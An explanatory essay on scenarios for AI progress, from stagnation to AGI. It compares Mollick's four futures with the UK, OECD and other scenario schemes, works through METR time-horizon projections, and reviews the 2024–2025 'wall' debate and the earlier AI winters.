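# Scenarios for AI progress, from stagnation to AGI, and the probabilities forecasters give them

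## What are the four scenarios, and where do they come from?

One common way to sort possible futures for artificial intelligence (AI) uses four scenarios. In the stagnation scenario, the most capable AI systems stay at about their present level, though their use may still spread. In the slow-gains scenario, systems keep improving, but each further gain takes longer than the last. In the exponential scenario, capability keeps doubling at about its recent rate on some stated measure, but systems do not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as humans at most or all cognitive work. In the AGI scenario, systems reach that level within the period considered.

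This four-way version follows the last chapter of *Co-Intelligence* (2024), a book by Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Mollick was writing for general readers who wanted to know how to work with chatbots, which helps explain several features of the scheme, including its vagueness.

### Mollick's four futures

Ethan Mollick named his four scenarios As Good as It Gets, Slow Growth, Exponential Growth and The Machine God. One reader's chapter notes on his book *Co-Intelligence* give a usable outline of each.

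In the "As Good as It Gets" scenario, AI does not improve significantly further because developers run out of training text or regulators step in. Mollick thought this unlikely, but observed that most people and organisations were planning for it. In a 2024 talk for the video publisher Big Think, which NAB Amplify summarised, he ranked it the least likely of the four. He added that even if work on the core language models stopped at once, another ten years of fitting them to tools and industries would still cause disruption.

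In the Slow Growth scenario, AI improvement drops to 10–20% a year. Mollick's reasons included the cost of training, a shortage of good text, and the technical limits of large language models (systems that learn by predicting text), for which he cited Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He also said that innovation in general is slowing, its pace halving every 13 years, because researchers must learn more before they can add anything. He thought AI might help with that.

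In the Exponential Growth scenario, AI keeps improving at its recent pace. AI-assisted hacking, marketing and policing spread faster than governments can regulate them, and people may end up with far less work to do. In the Big Think talk, Mollick said that AI capability doubles every five to nine months, compared with 24 to 26 months for Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for computer chips.

The two middle cases are far apart. In the faster one, capability doubles every five to nine months, which multiplies it by between 2.5 and 5.3 in a year. In Slow Growth, it grows by 10–20% a year and takes about 3.8 to 7.3 years to double. Growth at a fixed percentage is exponential, but both NAB Amplify and Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describe Slow Growth as linear, which means adding a fixed amount each year. Over a decade, something that starts at 100 reaches 250 if it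 adds 15 a year, but passes 400 if it grows 15% a year. The percentage is also hard to interpret because "AI capability" has no agreed unit.

Accounts of The Machine God differ more seriously. The chapter notes and Knowledge at Wharton both describe it as AI becoming sentient. NAB Amplify describes it as AGI, a machine smarter than a human at almost all tasks. *Book Review (mini): Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick* describes it as the end of human dominance. These are separate claims, because a system could in principle do every cognitive job in the economy without being sentient or ruling anyone. Only the AGI reading is useful for questions about capability.

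Mollick thought As Good as It Gets and The Machine God unlikely, and Slow Growth and Exponential Growth the most likely. Wink's *Living and working with AI* quotes a passage from Mollick's book that contrasts "the more likely second and third scenarios" with a fixation on superintelligent machines. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he gives a small probability to a sentient computer. Superintelligence and sentience both differ from AGI, and superintelligence is clearly a higher target, so these passages don't show that Mollick thinks AGI is unlikely. The phrase "more likely" also comes with no percentage or date.

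Mollick stressed the middle cases partly because, he argued, dwelling on superintelligence takes away people's sense that they have choices to make. He preferred to direct attention to the many small catastrophes that AI could bring. The reviewer found this unconvincing, since discussing a large danger can spur people to act as easily as it can discourage them. The objection seems right, and how a future makes readers feel also has no bearing on its probability.

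Mollick's own view has since moved towards Exponential Growth. In *The Shape of the Thing* (Mollick, March 2026), he described rapid exponential improvement across a range of tests, with few signs of slowdown. On one set of graduate-level science questions, graduate students with access to Google score 34% outside their own field and about 70% inside it, while the best AI systems scored 94%. A score of 94% cannot double, so results like this show fast progress but don't establish that it is exponential. He allowed that improvement might stall, but wrote "I wouldn't bet on it." His main reason was recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI systems to build better AI systems and so speed up progress. He also said that nobody knows whether the current kind of model has a limit.

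Later in 2026, Mollick said in a podcast interview, Sana's *Ethan Mollick*, that he was somewhat surprised exponential growth had not slowed much. He also suggested that a runaway takeoff might be less dramatic than people expect as long as AI stays "jagged", his word for systems that do some hard things well and some easy things badly. By June, Mollick (2026) was describing his 2024 book as being about a world of chatbots and earlier models, in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*. Penguin Random House (2026) lists the book's sequel for 20 October.

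### The vocabulary of capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Developers train a model by using computers to adjust billions of its internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Training compute is the computation this takes, and inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model. Developers can improve performance by increasing either one, by training a larger model or by letting a finished model work longer on each problem.

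A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's prediction error and its size, training data and training compute. Typically, the error falls by a similar fraction each time compute grows by a given factor. If that factor is ten, each further reduction takes ten times as much compute as the one before. A scaling law does not measure how much more a person can do with a model whose error is slightly lower, which is harder to determine.

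Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked and revised. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get close to full marks, so their scores no longer show which is better.

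A time horizon has no such built-in maximum, though the available tasks limit what researchers can measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The research group METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) publishes the best-known series, chiefly for software tasks. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the 50% time horizon of frontier models rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a factor of 180, or about seven and a half doublings in 23 months, roughly one every three months. This estimate is crude because it uses only two data points, and a 50% success rate is far below what most employers would accept. The office also cautions that the measure does not imply the same autonomy in other kinds of work.

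The definition of AGI given at the start is one of several in use. Some forecasters require a machine to outperform humans at every task, while others require this for most economically valuable work.

All of these terms describe capability, which is what a system can do. Adoption is how much people use it, and either can rise without the other. Mollick noted that test scores had soared while remarkably little had changed in most organisations. Even if capability stagnated, an office manager could see dramatic change as existing AI spread to every desk. The Government Office for Science scores capability and adoption separately on scales of 1 to 5. Two of its scenarios have the same capability score of 1 but adoption scores of about 1 and 3, and its most capable scenario scores 4 for adoption while a less capable one scores 5.

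Mixing up AI's abilities with its deployment can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as ability, was 2116.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a possible future that someone describes to plan for it, while a forecast gives the probability of an event. Their methods differ so much that a list of scenarios contains almost no information about how likely each one is.

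The UK Government Office for Science documented how it chose its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which it developed in 2023. Officials began with five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. They gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and then experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. No one selected scenarios for likelihood at any stage. Officials also deliberately left out largely benign futures, since a future without problems gives policymakers nothing to test a policy against. The fact that most of the scenarios are grim therefore doesn't show that the experts expected a grim future, and it would be wrong to give each scenario a fifth of the probability.

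The 2026 edition leaves estimates of likelihood out of its scope. The argument for this is that under deep uncertainty, where even the range of outcomes is unknown, a probability may imply more knowledge than anyone has. O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future* describes a common version of scenario planning, in which planners cross two uncertainties to make four quadrants and then look for actions that make sense in all of them.

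Sarma and colleagues go further and recommend treating forecasts themselves as a way to structure scenarios. They point out that defence planners prepare for an attack they consider improbable if its consequences would be bad enough. They add that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. This is sound advice about preparation, but anyone dividing a finite budget among contingencies needs at least rough probabilities, even if nobody writes them down.

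Scenarios are also harder to separate from forecasts than the planners suggest. The 2026 edition declines to estimate likelihoods, but its key findings include a very confident forecast that AI capabilities "will continue to increase".

### Other schemes

Several organisations have divided the possible futures differently. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sorts scenarios by whether AI-automated research produces fast or gradual progress, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the technology. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* uses the pace of AI progress and the readiness of the workforce.

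| Scheme | What separates the cases | The cases | Lowest case for capability | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mollick, 2024 | Pace of improvement, plus the arrival of a "machine god" | As Good as It Gets; Slow Growth; Exponential Growth; The Machine God | No significant improvement | None stated |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 set | Five uncertainties; capability score in brackets | AI Disappoints (1); AI "Wild West" (3); AI Disrupts the Workforce (4); Unpredictable Advanced AI (5); Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (5) | Some improvement, slower than many expected | 2030 |
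| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | Six uncertainties, in three capability trajectories | Slowed: Slow Burn, Open Frontier. Continued: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy. Taken off: Take-Off | Systems substantially more capable than those of 2026 | 2030 |
| Centre for Future Generations | Fast or gradual progress; centralised or decentralised development | Five, among them Plateau and Big AI, with two endings each | Sharply diminishing returns, narrow but useful applications | About 2029 |
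| World Economic Forum | Exponential or gradual AI progress; workforce ready or unready | Supercharged Progress; The Age of Displacement; Co-Pilot Economy; Stalled Progress | Gradual progress | 2030 |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has four as well: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates.

In the table, only Mollick includes a true standstill. The British officials' lowest capability score, 1 out of 5, still means systems well beyond today's. In the World Economic Forum's Stalled Progress scenario, AI advances gradually and visibly, but the economy's ability to use it stalls, mostly because workers lack the skills. Matching scenarios across these schemes by title would therefore pair the wrong cases. The Forum's grid is also of limited use for questions about capability because it distinguishes only two paths for the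 technology. Two of its four futures have the same exponential AI progress and differ only in the workforce.

Economists have divided the scenarios differently. *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023) has one business-as-usual scenario, in which economic growth continues along its historical path, and two in which AGI arrives. Wages and output depend more on whether machines can replace scarce labour than on how fast AI progresses short of that point.

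### Where the four-way division breaks down

Three of the scenarios, stagnation, slow gains and exponential growth, describe how fast AI improves, while the fourth, AGI, describes a level of capability it might reach. A forecaster can therefore expect both slow gains and AGI without contradiction.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is three doublings above today's systems on some agreed scale of capability. If capability doubles every six months, AGI arrives in a year and a half. If it grows 20% a year, AGI takes about eleven years, and at 10% a year, about twenty-two. AGI arrives in all three cases, and the growth rate affects only when.

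Slowing progress keeps AGI away for good only if there is a ceiling below AGI, and slowing does not by itself create one. If each year's gain is half the last (1, then 1/2, then 1/4), the total never exceeds 2. If the gains instead shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, though very slowly. Both series fit the description "each further gain takes longer than the last". People who cite diminishing returns against AGI therefore often argue only that progress will slow, when they need to argue that it will stop short of AGI.

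The exponential scenario has the opposite difficulty, since fast growth may not leave much room to stay below AGI. In the British scheme's middle trajectory, current trends continue to 2030 and AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. The same publication's glossary defines AGI as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks. By that definition, continued progress already reaches AGI, so there is no "exponential, without AGI" case for 2030. The scheme's third trajectory, in which progress speeds up, does not clearly match any of Mollick's four scenarios unless one assumes that acceleration always ends in AGI.

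A single path can also pass through several cases. In the British Slow Burn scenario, progress slows only after 2028, so until then the world looks like one of continued rapid gains. The outlook to 2040 then raises the possibility of sudden breakthroughs from new model designs. The Centre for Future Generations gives its Plateau scenario two endings. In 2027, a fictional leading company bets on a training run with five times the compute of any earlier public model. In one ending, the result is a modest improvement and investors flee, while in the other, agents become markedly more reliable over long tasks. The story is the same until the endings split, so someone living through it in early 2027 could not have known which case they were in.

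For this reason, none of the scenarios means much without an end date. "Exponential growth without AGI" is an easy prediction to make for the next six months but a strange one for the next sixty years, given how many doublings that would involve. Mollick gives no date, which matters little in a book about working habits but makes it impossible to score his scenarios as forecasts.

We can repair the division by fixing a date and asking the questions in order. The first is whether AGI, on a stated definition, arrives by that date. If it does, the path belongs to the AGI scenario, however fast or slow the progress towards it. If it does not, the rate of progress over the period determines which of the other scenarios the path belongs to, with some rule for paths that change speed. For someone who expects capability to double every six months until AGI arrives in 2032, the same forecast falls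 under the exponential scenario for 2030 and the AGI scenario for 2035.

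## How can the scenarios be put into numbers?

To turn the four scenarios into numbers, a forecaster needs a measure of capability, its value today, a rule for how it changes and an end date. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) provides all of these. The OECD published the paper in February 2026 as a baseline for analysing future developments, and it draws on evidence available up to October 2025.

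They called their scenarios Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates, which roughly match the stagnation, slow-gains, exponential and AGI scenarios. They described each one in words, scored it on nine abilities, and projected the length of tasks that AI systems could complete by mid-2030, but they gave no probabilities.

### What AI can do in each scenario

In the Progress Stalls scenario, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025, though developers have made them easier to use and built them into more products. They quickly finish some tasks that take people hours. But they still hallucinate (state false things as fact), lose track during longer tasks, and need people to write detailed prompts and check the results.

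In the Progress Slows scenario, AI systems are useful assistants. They can handle well-defined computer tasks that take a person hours or days, and they reason at a researcher's level on structured problems in mathematics and science. People still have to define the tasks and review important decisions. The systems learn little after release, and robots work mostly in controlled places such as warehouses and laboratories.

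In the Progress Continues scenario, the five years to 2030 bring as much change as the five years before. With only high-level directions, AI systems complete many entirely digital professional tasks that take a person about a month. They learn on the job to some extent, with the help of databases and regular retraining. Robots manage some complex tasks outside factories.

In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive abilities. Systems pursue broad goals, revise them when circumstances change, and learn continually as they work. Robots do complex jobs in many industries, but they generally lag behind people except in roles they were developed for.

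Hobbs and colleagues paired each scenario with an episode from the history of technology. For Progress Stalls, they chose the speed of airliners, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. For Progress Slows, they chose antibiotics, which researchers discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s before running out of easy ones to find. For Progress Continues, they chose Moore's law, since computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades. For Progress Accelerates, they chose DNA sequencing, whose cost efficiency improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

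The analogies illustrate four shapes of curve well, but they are weak evidence about AI because anyone can find a technology to match any shape. They also differ in what they measure. Airliner speeds levelled off at what was practical for most airlines, although engineers could still build faster planes, such as Concorde, which later carried passengers at twice the speed of sound. Moore's law is the most informative of the four because it shows that exponential growth can last a long time, with a doubling every two years for five decades, or about 25 doublings.

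The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, brought the scenarios to a wider audience. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) presented all four, with their causes and historical analogies, and wrote that there was "little expert consensus" on which was most likely. Their use of the scheme isn't independent support for it, because seven of the nine experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed also worked on the report, one as its chair and six as senior advisers.

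### Scores for nine abilities

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators rate AI on nine human abilities, from level 1 to level 5, where 5 is roughly human level. AI researchers and psychologists helped develop the indicators. Hobbs and colleagues started from the published ratings and then chose scores for each scenario.

| Ability | Late 2024, and Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | AGI variant |
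|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

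Metacognition here means a system's ability to monitor its own reasoning and judge how confident to be. Robotic intelligence means being able to act independently in a natural environment, which takes more than handling objects well.

AGI appears only as a variant of Progress Accelerates. The version that Hobbs and colleagues used requires human-level scores on all nine abilities, so robots must reach human level too. If only cognitive work counts, Progress Accelerates already includes AGI, because the seven non-physical abilities all reach level 5. When comparing this scheme with an AGI forecast, it therefore matters whether the forecast requires physical skill, since that could move the date by years.

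Seven other variants allow for uneven progress. In Forgetful AI, a version of Progress Continues, memory stays at level 3, which keeps problem solving at level 3 and social interaction at level 2. In Digital-Only AI, the robotics scores stay at level 2. In Simple AI Agents, progress has largely stalled, but better self-monitoring lets systems carry out simple computer tasks on their own. In the most extreme variant, Superintelligence, AI exceeds human level on all seven non-robotic abilities.

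The scores can show which abilities lag, but not how fast AI is improving. The step from 2 to 3 need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5, so a rise of one level every two years could be slow, steady or explosive progress. The levels are also coarse. In Progress Slows, AI systems get better at remembering key facts, but their memory score stays at 3. Hobbs and colleagues set the scenario scores by judgement, so they call them hypothetical.

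The judgement matters because others have drawn different conclusions from similar assumptions. If trends continue, AI matches most humans by 2030 in the Government Office for Science's scenarios, but it stays below human level on all nine abilities in the OECD's version.

### Projecting the length of tasks

To get a measure with proper units, Hobbs and colleagues used the time horizon. For software tasks, they started from 137 minutes at a 50% success rate, the result for GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025. (One sentence of their paper gives 217 minutes, apparently a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.) They assumed that the time horizon doubles every seven months, the average since 2019 that METR's researchers reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

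Each scenario then has its own rule:

- In Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once more and stops, at 274 minutes.
- In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so the first four take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months.
- In Progress Continues, every doubling takes 7 months.
- In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first four take 7, 6.3, 5.7 and 5.1 months.

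One formula covers the last three. Let d be the time the first doubling takes and r the ratio of each doubling's time to the previous one, so that r is 1.3, 1 or 0.9. The time for n doublings is

T = d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹.

Multiplying both sides by r gives rT = dr + dr² + … + drⁿ. Subtracting this from the first line cancels everything except the first and last terms, which leaves T(1 − r) = d(1 − rⁿ), and so

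T = d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

If r is 1, the formula divides by zero, but every doubling then takes d months, so T = nd.

| Doublings | 50% time horizon | Months, Slows | Months, Continues | Months, Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 hours | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 9.1 hours | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 4 | 37 hours | 43 | 28 | 24 |
| 8 | 585 hours | 167 | 56 | 40 |
| 20 | 2.4 million hours | 4,411 | 140 | 61 |

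When r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so T never exceeds d/(1 − r). With d = 7 and r = 0.9, that limit is 70 months. The formula fits infinitely many doublings into that period, so if the first doubling starts in November 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in about September 2031. The formula gives this result because it assumes that the speed-up never ends. No real quantity can become infinite, so something would have to break the pattern before then, such as a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take. A forecaster who assumes that each doubling takes a constant percentage less time than the last is therefore also assuming that the time horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date, even if they don't intend to.

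When r is above 1, there is no such limit, and no ceiling either. At r = 1.3, the horizon grows roughly as the 2.6th power of time. This is slower than any exponential, but the horizon still gains more minutes each year than it did the year before. Twenty doublings would take about 368 years.

### The results for mid-2030

Hobbs and colleagues applied the same rules to six other kinds of task, using data from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). All the results are for a 50% success rate except the one for driving, which is measured by how long a car goes without needing a person to intervene.

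| Task | Starting horizon | Doubling time, months | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 | 1 day | Over 1 month | 1 month | Over 1 month |
| Mathematics problems | 119 minutes | 2.9 | 3 hours | 17 days | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over 1 month |
| Autonomous driving | 93 minutes | 20 | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |
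| General computer use | 1.8 minutes | 4 | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |
| Web navigation | 2.5 minutes | 5 | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | Over 1 month |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 6 | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over 1 month |

The software row is more reliable than the rest, since METR cautioned that the data for many of the other benchmarks are less robust. The science row contains an error, because it gives AI a longer horizon if progress slows than if it continues. It's also hard to imagine a science exam question that would take a month. The entries seem to be rounded down, since 274 minutes appears as 4 hours.

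The days in this table are 24-hour days. Hobbs and colleagues capped every projection at 43,830 minutes, which they described as roughly one month. That is the length of an average calendar month, including nights and weekends. The 24 days for software are 137 minutes doubled eight times, or about 585 hours, which would take a person working 40 hours a week nearly 15 weeks. The 2 days in Progress Slows are about 58 hours by the formula, or roughly a week and a half of work.

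So a reader who takes the 24 days as working days will underestimate the projection by a factor of about three. The mismatch also affects the written scenario, in which AI does month-long professional tasks in 2030. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, and a horizon that doubles every seven months reaches that length by mid-2029.

Requiring a higher success rate, by contrast, lowers the estimate. Hobbs and colleagues put GPT-5's horizon at only 26 minutes for an 80% success rate, and eight doublings would raise that to 111 hours, or nearly three working weeks. Bengio and colleagues similarly projected from the same trend that by 2030 AI systems would complete software tasks lasting several days 80% of the time. They added that even 80% is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professional settings.

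The assumed doubling time of seven months is a bigger source of uncertainty. METR's researchers thought it might already have fallen to about four months in 2024. With a constant four-month doubling time, the software horizon reaches about 37,000 hours by mid-2030, about 64 times the OECD's figure for Progress Continues. If the doubling time starts at four months but each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, the horizon still reaches about 180 hours, or a month of full-time work. The starting rate can therefore matter as much as the choice of scenario, so a forecast that "progress slows" is hard to interpret unless it states the rate progress slows from.

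### How sensitive are the dates?

Hobbs and colleagues called their 10% acceleration "relatively arbitrary" and tested alternatives. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the Progress Accelerates scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration it would arrive in 2037.

They didn't say how long a time horizon the scenario requires, but we can use the formula to estimate it at about twenty doublings from November 2025. Twenty doublings take 23 months at 30% acceleration (ending in October 2027), 106 months at 3% (September 2034) and 140 months at zero (July 2037), which matches all three dates. At the central 10%, they end in December 2030. A target much below 19 doublings or above 20.5 would miss at least one of these years.

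Twenty doublings turn 137 minutes into 2.4 million hours, or about 1,200 years of full-time work for one person. This is a strange threshold for human-level AI. It is also nearly twelve doublings beyond one month, the point at which Hobbs and colleagues assumed that the time horizon "breaks down as a useful indicator". The dates are therefore of little use as forecasts of when AI will match people. A lower threshold would make all of them earlier, and the constant-rate date would be seven months earlier for every doubling removed.

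They are more useful as a warning about how much depends on a number that nobody can measure yet. The arrival dates for 3% and 10% acceleration differ by almost four years. After two doublings, however, the two paths are only about two weeks apart, so they are hard to distinguish using early data.

### What METR had measured by May 2026

By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" for the leading model METR had tested, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

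The OECD's paths had barely separated by then. The three growing paths all give about 4 to 6 hours for May 2026, depending on whether the first doubling starts in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, or in November. Counting from November, Progress Continues doesn't reach 16 hours until mid-2027, and Progress Accelerates reaches it only about two months sooner. So the measured horizon was ahead of all four scenarios, including the one meant to represent dramatic progress.

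Progress Stalls fared worst. It capped the horizon at 4.6 hours until 2030, but the horizon was already 12 hours in February 2026, according to the figure cited by the Government Office for Science.

It is less certain how far AI was ahead of the other paths, partly because METR changed its tasks in the meantime. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new task suite in January. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, but GPT-5's rose from 137 to 214 minutes, so some of the apparent growth comes from the new test. If we restart the projections from 214 minutes, the ceiling in Progress Stalls rises to 7.1 hours, still below the bottom of METR's interval. Progress Continues, counted from August 2025, gives 8.7 hours for May 2026, just inside the interval. The measurement is therefore strong evidence against the OECD's version of a stall, but it doesn't prove that progress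 was faster than a seven-month doubling time.

The start date is also unclear. The 24 days for software imply 56 months of doubling before mid-2030, so a start in about November 2025. The 14 days for web navigation imply about 65 months, so a start in about February 2025. Either the start dates differ between tasks or Hobbs and colleagues rounded the doubling times in their table.

The estimate was also at the limit of what METR could measure with its tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length. To find where that curve falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that are long enough for the model to fail, and its original suite stopped at 16 hours. The interval from 8.5 to 55 hours spans 2.7 doublings, or about 19 months of progress at the OECD's standard rate.

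AI could still stagnate at a level above the ceiling in Progress Stalls. Hobbs and colleagues noted that it could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. But anyone who now expects AI to stop at its present level has to place the software plateau well above the 4 hours the OECD chose.

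## Could AI progress stop at today's level?

AI progress would stop at today's level only if the methods that now improve the most capable systems all failed at about the same time, or if something external stopped developers from using them. In the first case, larger training runs would no longer produce better models. Neither would reasoning training, in which developers reward a model for working step by step towards answers that a computer can check. Developers would also have to find no new method to replace either one. In the second case, a single cause could be enough, such as a loss of money, chips or legal permission, but it would have to stop every leading developer, because progress would continue if even one kept going.

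### The case for a technical halt

Hobbs and colleagues gave reasons for and against their Progress Stalls scenario. By late 2025 there were signs that making models larger was improving them less than developers had expected. Training models to reason works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding, and the gains may not carry over to other work. Researchers might also fail to find another idea as fruitful as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

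Part of the disagreement is about how language models solve problems. Some researchers argue that they mostly memorise and interpolate, and that their vast knowledge hides weak reasoning. If so, there may be a limit to performance that more training of the same kind cannot overcome at a reasonable cost. Others have found that models form and combine abstract concepts, although they still do worse on problems unlike those in their training data. Hobbs and colleagues left the question open.

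Their main argument against a stall is that researchers will probably keep finding better algorithms. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. After five more years at that rate, the same computers could do the work of about 180 times as many. Even at a quarter of the rate, they could do the work of nearly four times as many. But some of this progress may depend on ever larger experiments, in which case it would slow once compute stopped growing.

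Hobbs and colleagues also pointed out that even disappointing returns would bring some progress. This seems to me the stronger objection, since most of the reasons for expecting a stall are reasons for expecting slow gains. A standstill would require several failures at once. If larger runs, reasoning training and the search for new methods each had an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be less than 3%. The chances aren't independent, because a deep flaw in how these models reason could undermine all three, but someone who predicts a standstill needs to argue that such a flaw exists.

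### The "wall" of 2025

People have already announced a halt in AI progress once, in November 2024. That month, several news organisations reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains had levelled off from scaling up pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "there is no wall".

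When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it seemed to prove the sceptics right. It was the company's largest model so far, and OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input text as it did for the model's predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a far cheaper model with reasoning training. But GPT-4.5 reached the top of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers that July.

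GPT-4.5 quadrupled its smaller predecessor's mathematics score, so these results aren't evidence that scaling had stopped working. GPT-4.5 was a poor buy because a cheaper method had started working better.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and had nearly the opposite reception. It did well on benchmarks and set a record on METR's time horizon, but many ChatGPT users disliked it. OpenAI had removed its older models from ChatGPT overnight, and people missed GPT-4o's warm manner. The software that chose between a fast and a slow version of GPT-5 also broke on the first day, which Altman admitted made the model seem much less intelligent. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Commentators who had waited more than two years for a successor to GPT-4 took the disappointment as further evidence that AI progress had hit a wall. But GPT-5 was a weak test of scaling, because Epoch AI estimates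 that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5.

User opinion and benchmarks disagreed because they measure different things. People mostly ask chatbots questions that earlier models could already answer, so their votes depend heavily on tone and style and barely reflect a new ability to solve hard proofs. Many benchmarks consist of difficult questions with checkable answers. Reasoning training rewards models for answering such questions correctly, so benchmark scores can rise faster than usefulness.

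Progress continued after GPT-5. In the six months after its release, the time horizon of the best models more than tripled. More recently, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models had gone from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an essay from 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*) that every few months the public decides that AI is "hitting a wall" or that some breakthrough will change everything, while its abilities rise smoothly. Lockwood, in his notes on the essay, comments that this reinterprets scaling laws, much as people have reinterpreted Moore's law so that it still holds. He has a point, because gains from pretraining alone did disappoint,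 and progress stayed smooth partly because developers changed methods. The sceptics of 2024 were partly right about pretraining but wrong to infer that AI would stop improving.

A single release is poor evidence of a plateau, because it can disappoint due to its price, a product decision or one unlucky training run. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, six months of normal progress multiplies it by 1.8, which is well within the margin of error on the latest estimate. In a real plateau, several leading developers would release models for a year or more that failed to improve on tests where much higher scores were still possible.

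The same confusion arose again in November 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz noted in the weekly newsletter *AI #195* that it matched the leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks into a single score, though early feedback from users was unpromising. Two weeks later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged it intelligent but in many ways less useful than before. That judgment is a reason to choose another model, but it is weak evidence about the frontier, which had reached a new high on the ECI that month.

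### What the AI winters were like

Hobbs and colleagues mention earlier "winters", when funding and interest collapsed after AI failed to meet expectations. In 1966, a committee advising the American government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and funding for it largely ended. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities grew too fast. Britain cut its support sharply, and the American defence research agency also cut its AI funding that decade.

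The second winter began in the late 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems, which were programs built from rules that specialists wrote by hand, and found that they were expensive to maintain and tended to fail on unfamiliar cases. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these systems collapsed in 1987 because cheaper general-purpose machines had caught up.

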